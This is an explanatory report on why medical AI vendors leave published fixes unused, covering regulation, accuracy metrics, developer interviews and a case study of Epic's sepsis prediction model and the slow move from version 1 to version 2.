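# Why AI vendors leave known fixes unused: evidence from medical AI

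## How medical AI is built, cleared and bought

Medical AI is software trained on past patients' data to make judgments about new patients, such as whether a scan shows a tumor or how likely a patient on a ward is to need intensive care. Companies build much of it and sell or license it to hospitals. Independent researchers test these products, and sometimes they find a fault and publish a way to fix it. The company may then keep selling the product without the fix, in some cases for years. Medicine is a good field for studying why this happens because it is well documented. Researchers publish accuracy figures for named products, the US regulator lists the AI devices it allows on the market, and hospitals report in a federal survey what AI they use and how they check it.

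A vendor is the company that builds an AI product and sells or licenses it. The buyer is the organization that chooses and pays for the product. This is usually a hospital, so the buyer is often neither the clinician who uses the product nor the patient it affects.

### From patient records to the bedside

The Epic Deterioration Index, a fairly typical product to follow along this chain, is a score that predicts whether a patient on an ordinary hospital floor will die there or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Its vendor, Epic Systems, also sells electronic health record systems, the software in which hospitals keep patients' charts. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic held 41.3% of the US inpatient market for these systems in 2025.

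Patel and colleagues write that Epic trains its models on patient records from a small number of hospitals, then offers the models to other hospitals. A hospital can run the model as it arrives or first fine-tune it locally, adjusting its parameters on the hospital's own past records. Medical AI has drawn on narrow sources of data before. Grant's white paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, *AI in Health Care May Worsen Medical Racism*, cites a 2020 study that traced 71% of the US data behind medical deep-learning models to California, Massachusetts or New York. A hospital elsewhere may be running a model trained on few patients like its own.

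In the US, whether anyone outside the company reviews a medical AI product before sale depends on whether the law classifies it as a medical device. If it does, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews it. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts 1,614 authorizations on the agency's list of AI devices up to June 2026. About 76% were in radiology, and 96% came through 510(k) clearance, which requires a product to be substantially equivalent to a device already on sale.

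Software that works from the patient's chart can fall outside all this. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, sets out the conditions, and a product has to meet every one of them:

- It does not analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern such as a heart tracing.
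- It works from medical information about the patient, of the sort clinicians discuss with each other, or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports or offers recommendations to a health professional, and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

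An AI that reads X-rays or photographs of skin is therefore always a device. For software that reads the patient's chart, the classification depends largely on how time-sensitive the output is. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device and the agency intends to oversee it. The FDA reasons that people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions (automation bias), especially when they have no time to check them. For the same reason, its guidance classifies sepsis and stroke alarms as devices, along with software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen measurements from the record to warn of deterioration.

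On paper, a score that sends urgent alerts looks like a device, but decision support inside US record systems has mostly escaped device review. The guidance is not binding, and the boundary between devices and exempt software is open to argument. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, a 2026 article, gives the example of NarxCare, which scores patients for opioid risk and reaches clinicians without premarket review. One condition for the exemption is that clinicians can independently check how the software arrives at a score, which the article presents as doubtful for NarxCare.

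For many hospitals, buying predictive AI is barely a separate decision from buying a record system. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports from a federal survey that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI tied to their record system in 2024, and that 80% of those hospitals got at least some of it from the company that supplied the record system. Among hospitals on the market-leading record system, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of hospitals on any other. Size and wealth probably explain part of that gap, since 86% of hospitals that belong to a larger hospital system used predictive AI, compared with only 37% of independent ones. Still, the AI a hospital uses seems to depend heavily on what its record vendor supplies.

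The nurses and doctors who use a model are badly placed to notice that it is poor. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, points out that they see its alerts one patient at a time, and judging its error rate requires comparing scores with outcomes across thousands of patients. In the survey, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI said they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 71% said they had evaluated all or most, while 15% of respondents did not know. About half of the hospitals responded, usually through the chief information officer. Their answers establish that a check took place, but not how thorough it was or whether the vendor ever heard the result. Responsibility is also spread out, as Chang and colleagues found that 74% of these hospitals held more than one body accountable for evaluation.

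*Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways vendors get paid. One of its two lead authors works for a venture investor. A hospital can pay from its IT budget, where the software is a new cost that brings in no new revenue. An insurer can pay each time a clinician uses the tool, as with AI screening for diabetic eye disease, but when the paper was written, only two of more than 500 cleared devices had drawn over 10,000 insurance claims in four years. Some vendors take a share of the money their product saves or brings in, and the outcomes that trigger a payment need not be clinical. Some patients pay a fee themselves, for instance to have AI help read a mammogram. FDA clearance doesn't establish whether a tool is worth its price, so buyers have to judge that themselves.

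Patients bear most of the harm from errors. A deterioration score that misses a failing patient can leave them without help, and one that raises too many alerts can lead to needless tests, antibiotics or intensive-care transfers, and can cause staff to stop paying attention. There are also growing reports of patients being refused pain treatment because the opioid score flagged them. Vendors bear few of these consequences unless disclosure or liability rules make them.

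### Three measures of accuracy

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 have a disease. A model raises an alert on 150 of the 1,000, of whom 30 have the disease and 120 do not.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| No alert | 20 | 830 | 850 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that the model flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 30 of 150, or 20%. A nurse on this ward answers four false alarms for every true one, and 20 sick patients never trigger an alert.

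Positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is as well as on the model. Suppose the same model, unchanged, is used at a hospital where only 10 patients in 1,000 are sick, and it still catches 60% of them and wrongly flags about 13% of the healthy. For every 1,000 patients, it finds 6 who are sick and raises about 125 false alarms, so fewer than 5% of its alerts are correct.

Both measures also depend on the threshold, the score at which the model sounds an alert, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The example has 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and the AUROC is the fraction that the model ranks correctly, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance,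 and 1 means every pair is ranked correctly.

A model's AUROC can sound respectable even when most of its alerts are wrong. In one study that Patel and colleagues include, the Epic Deterioration Index had an AUROC of 0.80. At a threshold of 41, it caught half of the patients who deteriorated, and 6% of its alerts were correct. Raising the threshold to 54 increased the share of correct alerts to 14%, but the index then caught only 24% of the patients who deteriorated.

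Accuracy also varies from place to place. Across the seven hospitals in that study, all listed under Yale New Haven, the index's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. External validation, which tests a model on patients from places that did not supply its training data, can produce results well below the vendor's own. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.80 for the deterioration index, and the pooled figure from outside studies was close, at 0.79. For Epic's end-of-life index, the company reported 0.89, but the figure from outside studies was 0.76. Two of the three outside studies of that index covered only cancer patients, which may account for some of the drop, but the AUROC was still only 0.82 in the third, which covered more than 200,000 older adults.

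### What counts as a known mitigation

Plenty of published criticism of medical AI comes with a suggested remedy, and a vendor that ignores a suggestion has not necessarily done anything odd. The puzzle is sharper for what can be called a known mitigation, a fix that passes four tests:

1. Someone documented the fault, with evidence from the product itself or from a close copy.
2. Someone published a fix for that fault, in enough detail for the vendor to act on it.
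3. The fix worked outside the study that proposed it.
4. The vendor knew about both the fault and the fix. A public reply to the researchers would show this, as would a paper that the vendor's own staff helped to write.

The hardest requirement for a fix to meet is that it work outside its original study, and a vendor has good reason to hold back a fix that doesn't. A fix to a model is usually another model or a new threshold, and it can lose accuracy at a new hospital just as the original did. If a vendor with hundreds of customers changes its product based on one hospital's data, it may improve care there and worsen it elsewhere. A reported gain in sensitivity can also mislead. Suppose a revised version of the model in the worked example catches 35 of the 50 sick patients, up from 30, but raises 315 false alarms, up from 120. A paper could truthfully report that sensitivity had risen to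 70%, but only one alert in ten would be correct, and staff might start to ignore them all.

A fix can pass all four tests and still go unused for reasons unrelated to whether it works. For example, several independent teams may have shown that local fine-tuning makes a deterioration score clearly more accurate, and the vendor may have read their papers. Someone still has to extract and clean each hospital's records, refit the model and test it again. If the product is a cleared device, the change may need a new submission unless the FDA has agreed in advance to a change control plan that covers it. The vendor may earn nothing extra for the work, because the hospital pays the same fee for the record system either way. The hospital may never ask for the fix, because its clinicians see single alerts and its committee may have no performance figures of its own. The work may also be nobody's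 job at the vendor if the research group has published its results, the product team has other deadlines and customer support has logged no complaints.

### The candidate explanations

Three explanations for unused fixes are common, and each predicts something different about which fixes vendors take up.

One possible reason vendors leave known fixes unused is the cost of data. Many fixes need records or images from patients whom the original training set left out, and these are slow and expensive to collect and label. If this is the main obstacle, vendors should be quick to adopt fixes that need no new data, and they should adopt more of the other fixes once somebody else has paid for a dataset and released it for free.

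Another explanation is what regulators reward. A company that can sell its product without showing how it performs at new hospitals, or on different groups of patients, gains little from finding out. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, lists clearing devices by comparing them with older ones as a barrier to rigorous evaluation, along with misaligned financial incentives. If this explanation is right, vendors should mostly fix the problems regulators ask about, and products that no regulator reviews should do worse than cleared ones, or at least no better.

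The remaining common explanation is weak buyer demand. Vendors build what customers ask for, and hospitals may ask about price, integration with the record system and time saved well before they ask about error rates in a particular group of patients. If this explanation is right, vendors should release a fix soon after large buyers insist on it, even if it is expensive and no rule requires it.

Two rival explanations fit none of these. One is organizational. The people at the vendor who know about a fault may lack the authority to change the product, or may think the repair is someone else's job. If so, cheap fixes will sit unused even when buyers would welcome them, and vendors will adopt them once a named person is accountable for them. The other is that the fix was weaker than it looked. In that case, independent retests should show a smaller benefit than the first paper did, or a drawback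 it left out, and the vendor's inaction would need no further explanation.

These explanations can also reinforce one another. A vendor whose customers never ask about a fault has little reason to pay for the data that would correct it. If nobody pays for a second study, the vendor can continue to doubt the first one in good faith.

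## What developers know, and whose job they think the fix is

If a vendor doesn't know that its model fails on some patients, that is enough to explain why it left a fix unused, and we don't need to blame a tight budget or an indifferent regulator. The most direct way to find out whether vendors know is to ask the people who build the products.

For *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics* (2023), a team from Stanford University and the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 40 people at 15 US organizations that make predictive models for health care. The team chose the organizations from a list of about 100, aiming for a range of sizes and types. Twelve were software companies, two were health insurers and one was a hospital or health system. Recruitment ran from July 2019 to July 2020, and 40 of the 76 people contacted, mostly through LinkedIn,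 agreed to talk. Sixteen of the 40 held senior management roles, and senior managers can usually say more than engineers about why a company leaves something undone. Four of the organizations made products that predict deterioration or other adverse events, as the Epic Deterioration Index does.

### What they could name

As a group, the developers named many of the faults that outside critics had been writing about. They said a model that wrongly rates a patient as low risk could keep that patient from getting treatment. They knew that a model trained on one population may not work on another, and that too many alarms wear clinicians out. One brought up a then-recent audit that had found racial bias in a widely used care-management score. Another said that with records this messy, a team can miss that it has "overfitted a model to a big pile of garbage".

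So the premise holds in a general form, but the team did not design the study to count how many developers knew what, and not every interviewee named every harm. Developers may also know that models of this kind often fail on unfamiliar patients without knowing that their own product does. A vendor finds that out by testing the product on those patients or by reading about someone else's tests.

The team concluded from what developers told them that no robust procedures existed for assessing harm or deciding whether to address it. They did not inspect any company's procedures. If they are right, a company can employ many people who worry about bias and still have no measurement of the bias in its own model.

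### Who they expected to catch the harm

The interviewers never asked directly whose job it was to prevent these harms, but many of the developers raised it anyway. In *Not in my AI*, Nichol, Halley and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same 40 interviews and found eight ways in which developers distanced themselves from the harm. Some played it down by saying that health care was no different from social media or finance, that medicine without AI was worse, or that the problem was real but did not arise in their own product. Others accepted that their product could do harm but said that preventing it was someone else's responsibility.

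Developers often relied on clinicians to catch a model's mistakes, reasoning that the model only advises and a doctor or nurse decides. One developer thought clinicians were responsible for understanding the details of any algorithm they used. Relying on clinicians is reasonable when a single prediction is obviously wrong, but it works badly when a model misses one group of patients more often than another, because clinicians see scores one patient at a time. And when a deterioration score misses a patient, no alert appears, so the clinician has nothing to overrule. Clinicians also often assume that somebody vetted a tool before it reached them, according to earlier research cited by Fantus, Li and colleagues in *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers*.

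Other developers thought the fix was a job for regulators, though few of them knew much about the rules, and one doubted that regulation could work for products that keep changing. The FDA reviewed only a fairly small share of predictive products. It had also proposed to look less at each product and more at how a company develops its software, which would have left more of the checking to developers.

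A third group said the overall good their products would do justified the risks. One of them said the aim was to get health care to as many people as possible. That is a reason to sell the product, but it doesn't bear on whether to fix it. A deterioration score can save lives on balance and still miss patients whom a better version would catch.

Social scientists call this pattern diffusion of responsibility. When several parties could deal with a problem, each may leave it to the others. *When Innovation Leaves People Behind*, a 2026 article on commercial digital health, proposes dividing up the work explicitly. Developers would produce evidence from representative patients, regulators would examine accuracy by subgroup, buyers would consider it when they purchase, and health systems would monitor results afterward. Without such an assignment, according to the article, concerns about fairness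 may never lead to action.

Nichol and colleagues also found developers who accepted some responsibility, and almost none of them were among those who passed the problem on to others. One said that the people who built a model were partly to blame for the consequences if it wrongly flagged a patient. Another, using the example of software that approves or denies insurance claims, said that the data scientist often picks the threshold alone because nobody else involved understands the choice. This developer preferred to set it so that people got their claims paid.

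But few of these developers described doing anything to prevent a harm. The clearest exception was a developer who had helped steer a separate analytics team away from models that predicted cost. Nichol and colleagues suggest the others may not have known how to act or may have felt they lacked the power to. One developer sounded resigned about misuse by customers, saying "a company's gonna do what a company's gonna do."

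### Newer studies, mostly of other people

The vendor interviews are now more than six years old, and more recent studies have mostly sampled people who don't work for vendors. Fantus and colleagues (2026) held two focus groups in 2024 with 13 people who develop or research medical AI at five US academic institutions. Seven were graduate students or research assistants. The participants could describe the faults well, including models that identify white skin better than darker skin, but they had little formal training and had learned mainly from journals, social media and mentors. One said they had so little training that they could be making mistakes without knowing it. When participants spotted an ethical problem, they often left it unresolved because nobody had told them how to proceed.

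In *From Awareness to Action*, Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab (2026) surveyed 73 researchers at Dutch institutions who use machine learning in public health. Only one worked in the private sector. The paper concludes that understanding of fairness "outpaced implementation".

| Respondents' answer | Understands algorithmic fairness | Mitigates bias | Monitors fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all or minimally | 33 | 53 | 59 |
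| Moderately | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| Strongly or fully | 15 | 14 | 8 |

The gap between understanding and mitigation is almost entirely in the middle row. About as many people reported strong mitigation as reported strong understanding. The totals don't show whether these were the same people, but they are consistent with a simpler explanation, that researchers who know the subject well act on it and those who know it only partly don't. Ignorance may therefore explain more than the authors' phrase suggests. Half of the respondents said their organization had no training program on fairness, and none named internal training as a way they kept up with the subject. Only ten used formal fairness metrics, although 57 had noticed some form of bias in their work.

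The better recent evidence on people who build AI commercially comes from outside medicine. Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in practice*, questioned 34 AI practitioners, 23 by survey and 11 by interview. Half said that their team had found a problem with fairness, privacy, security or transparency and had not fixed it. Of the twelve who answered a question about what had stopped them, seven said that the fix would have taken too long, six that it would probably have made the system perform worse, five that it needed more staff effort than they could spare, and four that it cost too much. Nobody said that the team had no idea how to solve the problem, which is less striking given that the researchers recruited people who already had some knowledge of trustworthy AI or had worked on it.

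Of the 34 practitioners, 20 said privacy had come up in their projects, the most for any principle, and 13 said fairness had, the fewest. Baldassarre and colleagues attribute this to the law, since privacy statutes such as Europe's General Data Protection Regulation already bind companies and no comparably clear rule covers fairness. The practitioners' stated motives are consistent with this interpretation. Asked why they cared about trustworthiness, 27 agreed that they wanted to avoid breaking the law, more than agreed with any other reason. Keeping users and avoiding lost business drew the most disagreement, from eight practitioners. Baldassarre and colleagues think this may mean that practitioners don't expect faults in trustworthiness to lose them customers. That seems too strong, since 19 agreed with the motive, but losing customers does appear to worry these practitioners less than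 breaking the law.

### How a fix can go unmade without anyone rejecting it

These accounts suggest how a company can leave a fault unfixed without anyone deciding to. Suppose a hospital research group shows that a vendor's deterioration score misses patients over 80 more often than younger ones. The group publishes a refitted model that does better, and an engineer at the vendor reads the paper.

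Fixing a known fault isn't part of the engineer's assigned work. Developers interviewed for *This is Just a Prototype* (2020) felt responsible for finding bugs and keeping the project on schedule. They also had ethical worries, but these did not affect how they worked. Engineers also rarely decide what a product is for or what goes into the next version. *Integrating ethics in AI development*, a qualitative study of health care AI, cites a survey in which developers felt responsible for ethical design but said they could do little without backing from senior leaders. Yet much published advice is for developers. *Can AI developers avoid bias in public health applications?* reviews 51 articles from 2015 to 2024 that propose remedies for bias in health care AI and direct them at the people who build it. Engineers can follow that advice only if someone with authority makes fixing the fault part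 of their job.

Even if the engineer wins over a manager, the work needs funding and takes weeks from a schedule full of features that customers have asked for. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) interviewed 26 practitioners, most of them outside medicine, about projects in 23 countries. Sixteen put functional features ahead of fairness. A data science manager said that fairness lost out unless it was written into the product requirements, and an AI researcher called it "a cherry on top of the cake". None of these studies examined a company's accounts, so the lack of funding is an inference from complaints about time and staff.

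Many software companies have release gates, checks that a product must pass before it ships. If none of them tests accuracy in patients over 80, the next version of the score ships with the same fault. Only three of the 26 practitioners used explicit fairness metrics, and 12 described little or no evaluation of fairness. One said that, when time ran short, they would meet the deadline and tell the supervisor or customer that some fairness issues remained. A fairness gate would hold up the release until somebody either fixed the problem or took responsibility for shipping anyway. Journal review had a similar effect on one member of Fantus and colleagues' focus groups, who began to think seriously about ethics only when reviewers raised it.

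Performance targets can make the fix look like a poor use of time even to a manager who wants it. Suppose the score is right for 92% of 900 younger patients and 70% of 100 patients over 80, for an overall accuracy of 89.8%, and the team has time for one project. Correcting the fault would raise accuracy in the older group to 80% and overall accuracy to 90.8%. General tuning would raise accuracy in the younger group to 94% and leave the older group unchanged, for an overall accuracy of 91.6%. A team with a target for overall accuracy will choose the tuning. This prevents more errors in total but widens the gap between the groups from 22 points to 24, which the target doesn't measure. Eleven of the 26 practitioners used ordinary performance measures to judge fairness, and one thought that a model with more than 80% accuracy was fair.

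Sixteen of the 26 left fairness out of the decision when it competed with performance, usability or deadlines. Six treated it as negotiable. The other four put it first, and at least two of them said they would move a deadline for it. Boufaied and colleagues also found that ten of the 26 had no official documentation of fairness requirements, and one said everything went through internal meetings. Without documentation, a concern raised in a meeting can disappear when the person who raised it changes jobs.

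### The team that had to beg for data

Some obstacles lie outside the team that builds the model. Arriagada-Bruneau, López and Davidoff (2024), in *A Bias Network Approach (BNA) to Encourage Ethical Reflection Among AI Developers*, interviewed three developers of a Chilean model that extracts diseases, medications and other details from referrals on public hospital waiting lists. The model was a research project, and hospitals were not yet using it. The developers had no agreement with the health ministry at first, and the pandemic had closed off other sources of data. They asked 29 health services for records under Chile's transparency law, which lets an institution refuse if the request would take too much work. "We had to beg," one of them said. Twenty-three services sent more than five million referrals, but clinics had not recorded them in a uniform way.

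Developers who have had to plead for data can't be selective about whom it represents. Getting permission to use the data was also a bigger problem than its price, because the health services had little reason to spend staff time on somebody else's model.

Other weaknesses came from the team's own choices. To train and test the model, the developers labeled 5,000 referrals by hand, using only diagnoses longer than 100 characters. Dental cases made up 41% of the labeled set but only 12% of all referrals, partly because the team had a dentist and wanted to use that expertise. One developer said they had made no conscious decision about the mix because they thought of it as sampling, not as part of building the model. Another said they had really cared only about the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The team could have changed the mix without asking any hospital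 for more records, but they did not see it as a source of bias until outsiders asked them about it.

### Stated reasons and actual decisions

Interviews and surveys record the reasons people give. A developer who says there was no time may be right, but may also not know why a manager turned the work down, or may find "no time" easier to tell a stranger than "nobody cared". People who volunteer to discuss the harms of their products probably think about them more than their colleagues do. Altamirano and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe anyone's practice directly, and neither did the researchers who ran the other interviews and surveys here. None of them tracked a particular published fix inside a company to see who read it and what happened next.

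This evidence also makes it hard to separate the organizational explanation from weak demand and weak rules. A vendor that doesn't make accuracy in older patients a condition of release could start doing so. The practitioners' answers suggest it hasn't because no client put it in the requirements and no law demanded it in the way that the law demands privacy. If so, the fix may lack an owner only because demand and rules are weak. The clearest evidence for a separate organizational cause would be a fix that a buyer or regulator asked for but the vendor still didn't use. Internal tickets and release records would show this best, but vendors seldom publish them. Outsiders can usually establish only when researchers reported the fault, when the vendor answered, and when, if ever, the product changed.

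## A hospital sepsis alarm and the slow move to its corrected version

Those dates are public for the Epic Sepsis Model. Outside researchers documented the fault, Epic released a corrected version, and the company has told researchers how many customers run each version.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals have it, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. Doctors often can't be sure a patient has sepsis while it is developing, so hospitals want software that flags likely cases sooner. Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals switched it on.

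### What version 1 learned to predict

Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies each fact about the patient by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100. During training, a penalty on large weights helps keep the model from fitting quirks of the training data too closely. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters (hospital stays or emergency visits), as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

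Two design choices made the model look better than it was. The first was the label, the outcome that a model trains to predict. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and it dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Billing habits differ between hospitals and even departments. If clinicians miss a case, the hospital may never bill for it, and the patient is then recorded as not having sepsis. A model that misses the same patient is scored as correct. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who tested the model, said Epic had in essence built it to predict the cases that clinicians had spotted, at the moment they spotted them.

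The choice of label can change the results substantially. One hospital study that scored version 1 against diagnosis codes found an AUROC of 0.83, whereas the Michigan study, which used a clinical definition, found 0.63. The patients also differed, so the label may not explain the whole gap.

The other choice was to include antibiotics among the inputs, which can cause what researchers call label leakage. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at noon and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score enough to set off the alarm at 12:20, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 2:00. A test that counts every alarm raised before the criteria are met will credit the model with 100 minutes of warning, although the doctor had acted before the alarm.

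Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded scores from after a clinician had begun testing or treating for sepsis. Part of that last drop may come from having less data so early in a stay. But in 85% of the septic hospitalizations, clinicians had ordered at least one test or treatment for sepsis before the criteria were met, so for most of these patients the scores could have reflected what the staff already suspected.

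### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

The first prominent outside test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, appeared in June 2021. The Michigan team ran version 1 on 38,455 hospitalizations and found an AUROC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalized patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients developed sepsis, so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

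Epic disputed the findings on several grounds. It told Jercich that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases, and that a higher one would give nurses and attending physicians fewer false alarms. That is a fair point about the 12%, although the threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. It doesn't apply to the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

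Epic also told MedCity News (2021) that the study ignored "required fine tuning" before real-world use, and told Tech Brew (2021) that validation and tuning were work that "organizations need to do before deployment". But version 1's weights were fixed, so a hospital could change the threshold or choose who received the alerts, but not change how the model ranked patients.

Epic has a stronger case on definitions. Singh himself said the company's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over when sepsis begins. If sepsis is defined by billing codes and the time clinicians acted, version 1 may well have scored as high as Epic said. But a hospital that wants to find patients its doctors haven't noticed needs Singh's definition.

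Epic added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That is about 7% of the roughly 2,500 hospitalizations with sepsis in the study. The model flagged about 6,900 hospitalizations, or about 38 for each of those patients. A hospital could reasonably decide that catching 183 more patients in under a year is worth the effort of responding to that many alerts, or that its nurses would stop responding long before they reached the 38th.

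Later tests elsewhere also produced results well below Epic's range. Across nine hospitals in one network, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. An early warning would be especially useful in those hospitals.

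### Payments for adoption

Many hospitals had installed version 1 despite its weak performance. The Michigan researchers blamed easy integration with the record system and "loose federal regulations", in a passage that Healthcare Innovation quotes. A month after their paper, the health news outlet STAT reported another reason. Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Under an "honor roll" program that Epic launched in 2017, hospitals that started using the algorithms and made other technical upgrades could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

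Epic replied that it does not charge for the sepsis model and that the program is voluntary. To join, a hospital must run a sepsis prediction model, but it can use another company's or one it built itself. This makes the payments look less like a reward for using Epic's own product. Under the rules as Epic described them in 2021, a hospital already running version 1 met the sepsis requirement and would gain nothing from the program by switching to a better model. Epic has not published the full criteria, and its description does not tie the money to the model's accuracy at the hospital using it.

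### What version 2 changed

Epic released version 2 in November 2022, 17 months after the Michigan paper. The timing is consistent with Epic responding to criticism, but doesn't prove that it was. The new version changed the label, the type of model and how hospitals set it up.

The label is now Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that many researchers use. A patient meets it when clinicians suspect an infection and a standard score of organ failure rises by at least two points around the same time. In the data, a suspected infection means that clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. This definition is much closer to the illness than a billing code is, but it still depends partly on what clinicians do, because a patient whom nobody cultures or treats never counts as septic.

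The model is now a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Trees can capture combinations that a plain weighted sum misses, such as a heart rate that is worrying only when blood pressure is low. Hospitals can also now fine-tune the model locally, which changes how it ranks patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Version 2 triggered the live alerts while version 1 silently scored the same patients. The paper's authors included Singh and others from the 2021 study, who were among the model's best-known critics. The researchers set each version's threshold to catch 60% of septic patients so that they could compare false alarms.

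| Range across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |
| Patients flagged per true case | 7 to 14 | 4 to 8 |

The last row is 1 divided by the positive predictive value. In a hospital with 100 septic patients, both versions would catch 60. To find them, staff would have to assess 430 to 860 flagged patients with version 1, and 230 to 460 with version 2. So version 2 finds the same number of cases with roughly half the work, but most of the patients it flags still don't have sepsis.

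These figures count each patient once, at the first alarm. But the model issues a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse may want to know whether a patient is about to become septic. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for every case that began within the next 12 hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap at Tufts Medical Center. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 when they judged it by each patient's highest score and 0.62 when they judged every score separately. The positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%, so the number of flags per case rose from about 7 to 25.

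Version 2 seems to have fixed version 1's worst fault, which was that its scores mostly followed what doctors had already done. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or lactate (a blood test used in suspected sepsis), the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a large Massachusetts health system. They also found little or no loss when they dropped scores that followed culture or antibiotic orders, but dropping those that followed a lactate order cut the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

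The comparison between versions probably favors version 2 somewhat, because Wong and colleagues judged both by Sepsis-3, the definition that version 2 was trained on and version 1 was not. Dutta and colleagues provide a partial check. They also scored version 2 against two definitions it was not trained on and found AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.85. However, 6% to 7% of its alerts were correct by those definitions, compared with 11% by Sepsis-3.

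Epic advises hospitals to disregard Version 2's scores during the first hour unless a blood count has come back, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic before then. They made up 10% of septic encounters at Emory and 30% at Michigan. These patients get no early warning in practice, and the AUROCs in the table don't reflect that.

### Nearly three years later

Epic told Wong and colleagues that by August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 for live sepsis prediction. More than 100 organizations were still using version 1, although Epic had released the corrected version 33 months earlier.

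In May 2025, 125 organizations were live on version 1 and 78 on version 2, according to figures Epic gave Dutta and colleagues. Version 2 gained 17 organizations in about three months, which is fairly fast. If that pace held and every gain came from a hospital switching from version 1, the last organizations would leave version 1 in early 2027.

However, these figures count organizations rather than hospitals, and Epic gave no hospital count for version 1. Organizations on version 2 averaged nearly eight hospitals each, so if those on version 1 are mostly small, a clear majority of hospitals may already have switched. Some organizations may also appear in both counts, because a hospital can keep version 1 running in the background. It is safe to conclude that a great many patients were still being scored by a model with a well-publicized fault years after Epic had replaced it, but not that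 half of Epic's customers ignored the fix.

Michigan's data in the 2026 study begin on November 11, 2024, right after the hospital switched from version 1, which had sent its clinicians live alerts until then. Michigan's researchers wrote the best-known critique of the model, yet the hospital kept using it for more than three years after they published and for two years after a replacement existed, so ignorance can't explain the delay.

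### Why a hospital might stay on version 1

The software costs nothing extra, so a hospital's main expense in switching is its own labor. Mass General Brigham had to match each of the model's inputs to where its own records store that information. It then trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023 and tested it silently from March to August 2024 before considering clinical use. A hospital also has to choose a new threshold and can't copy another hospital's. To catch 60% of septic patients, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37.

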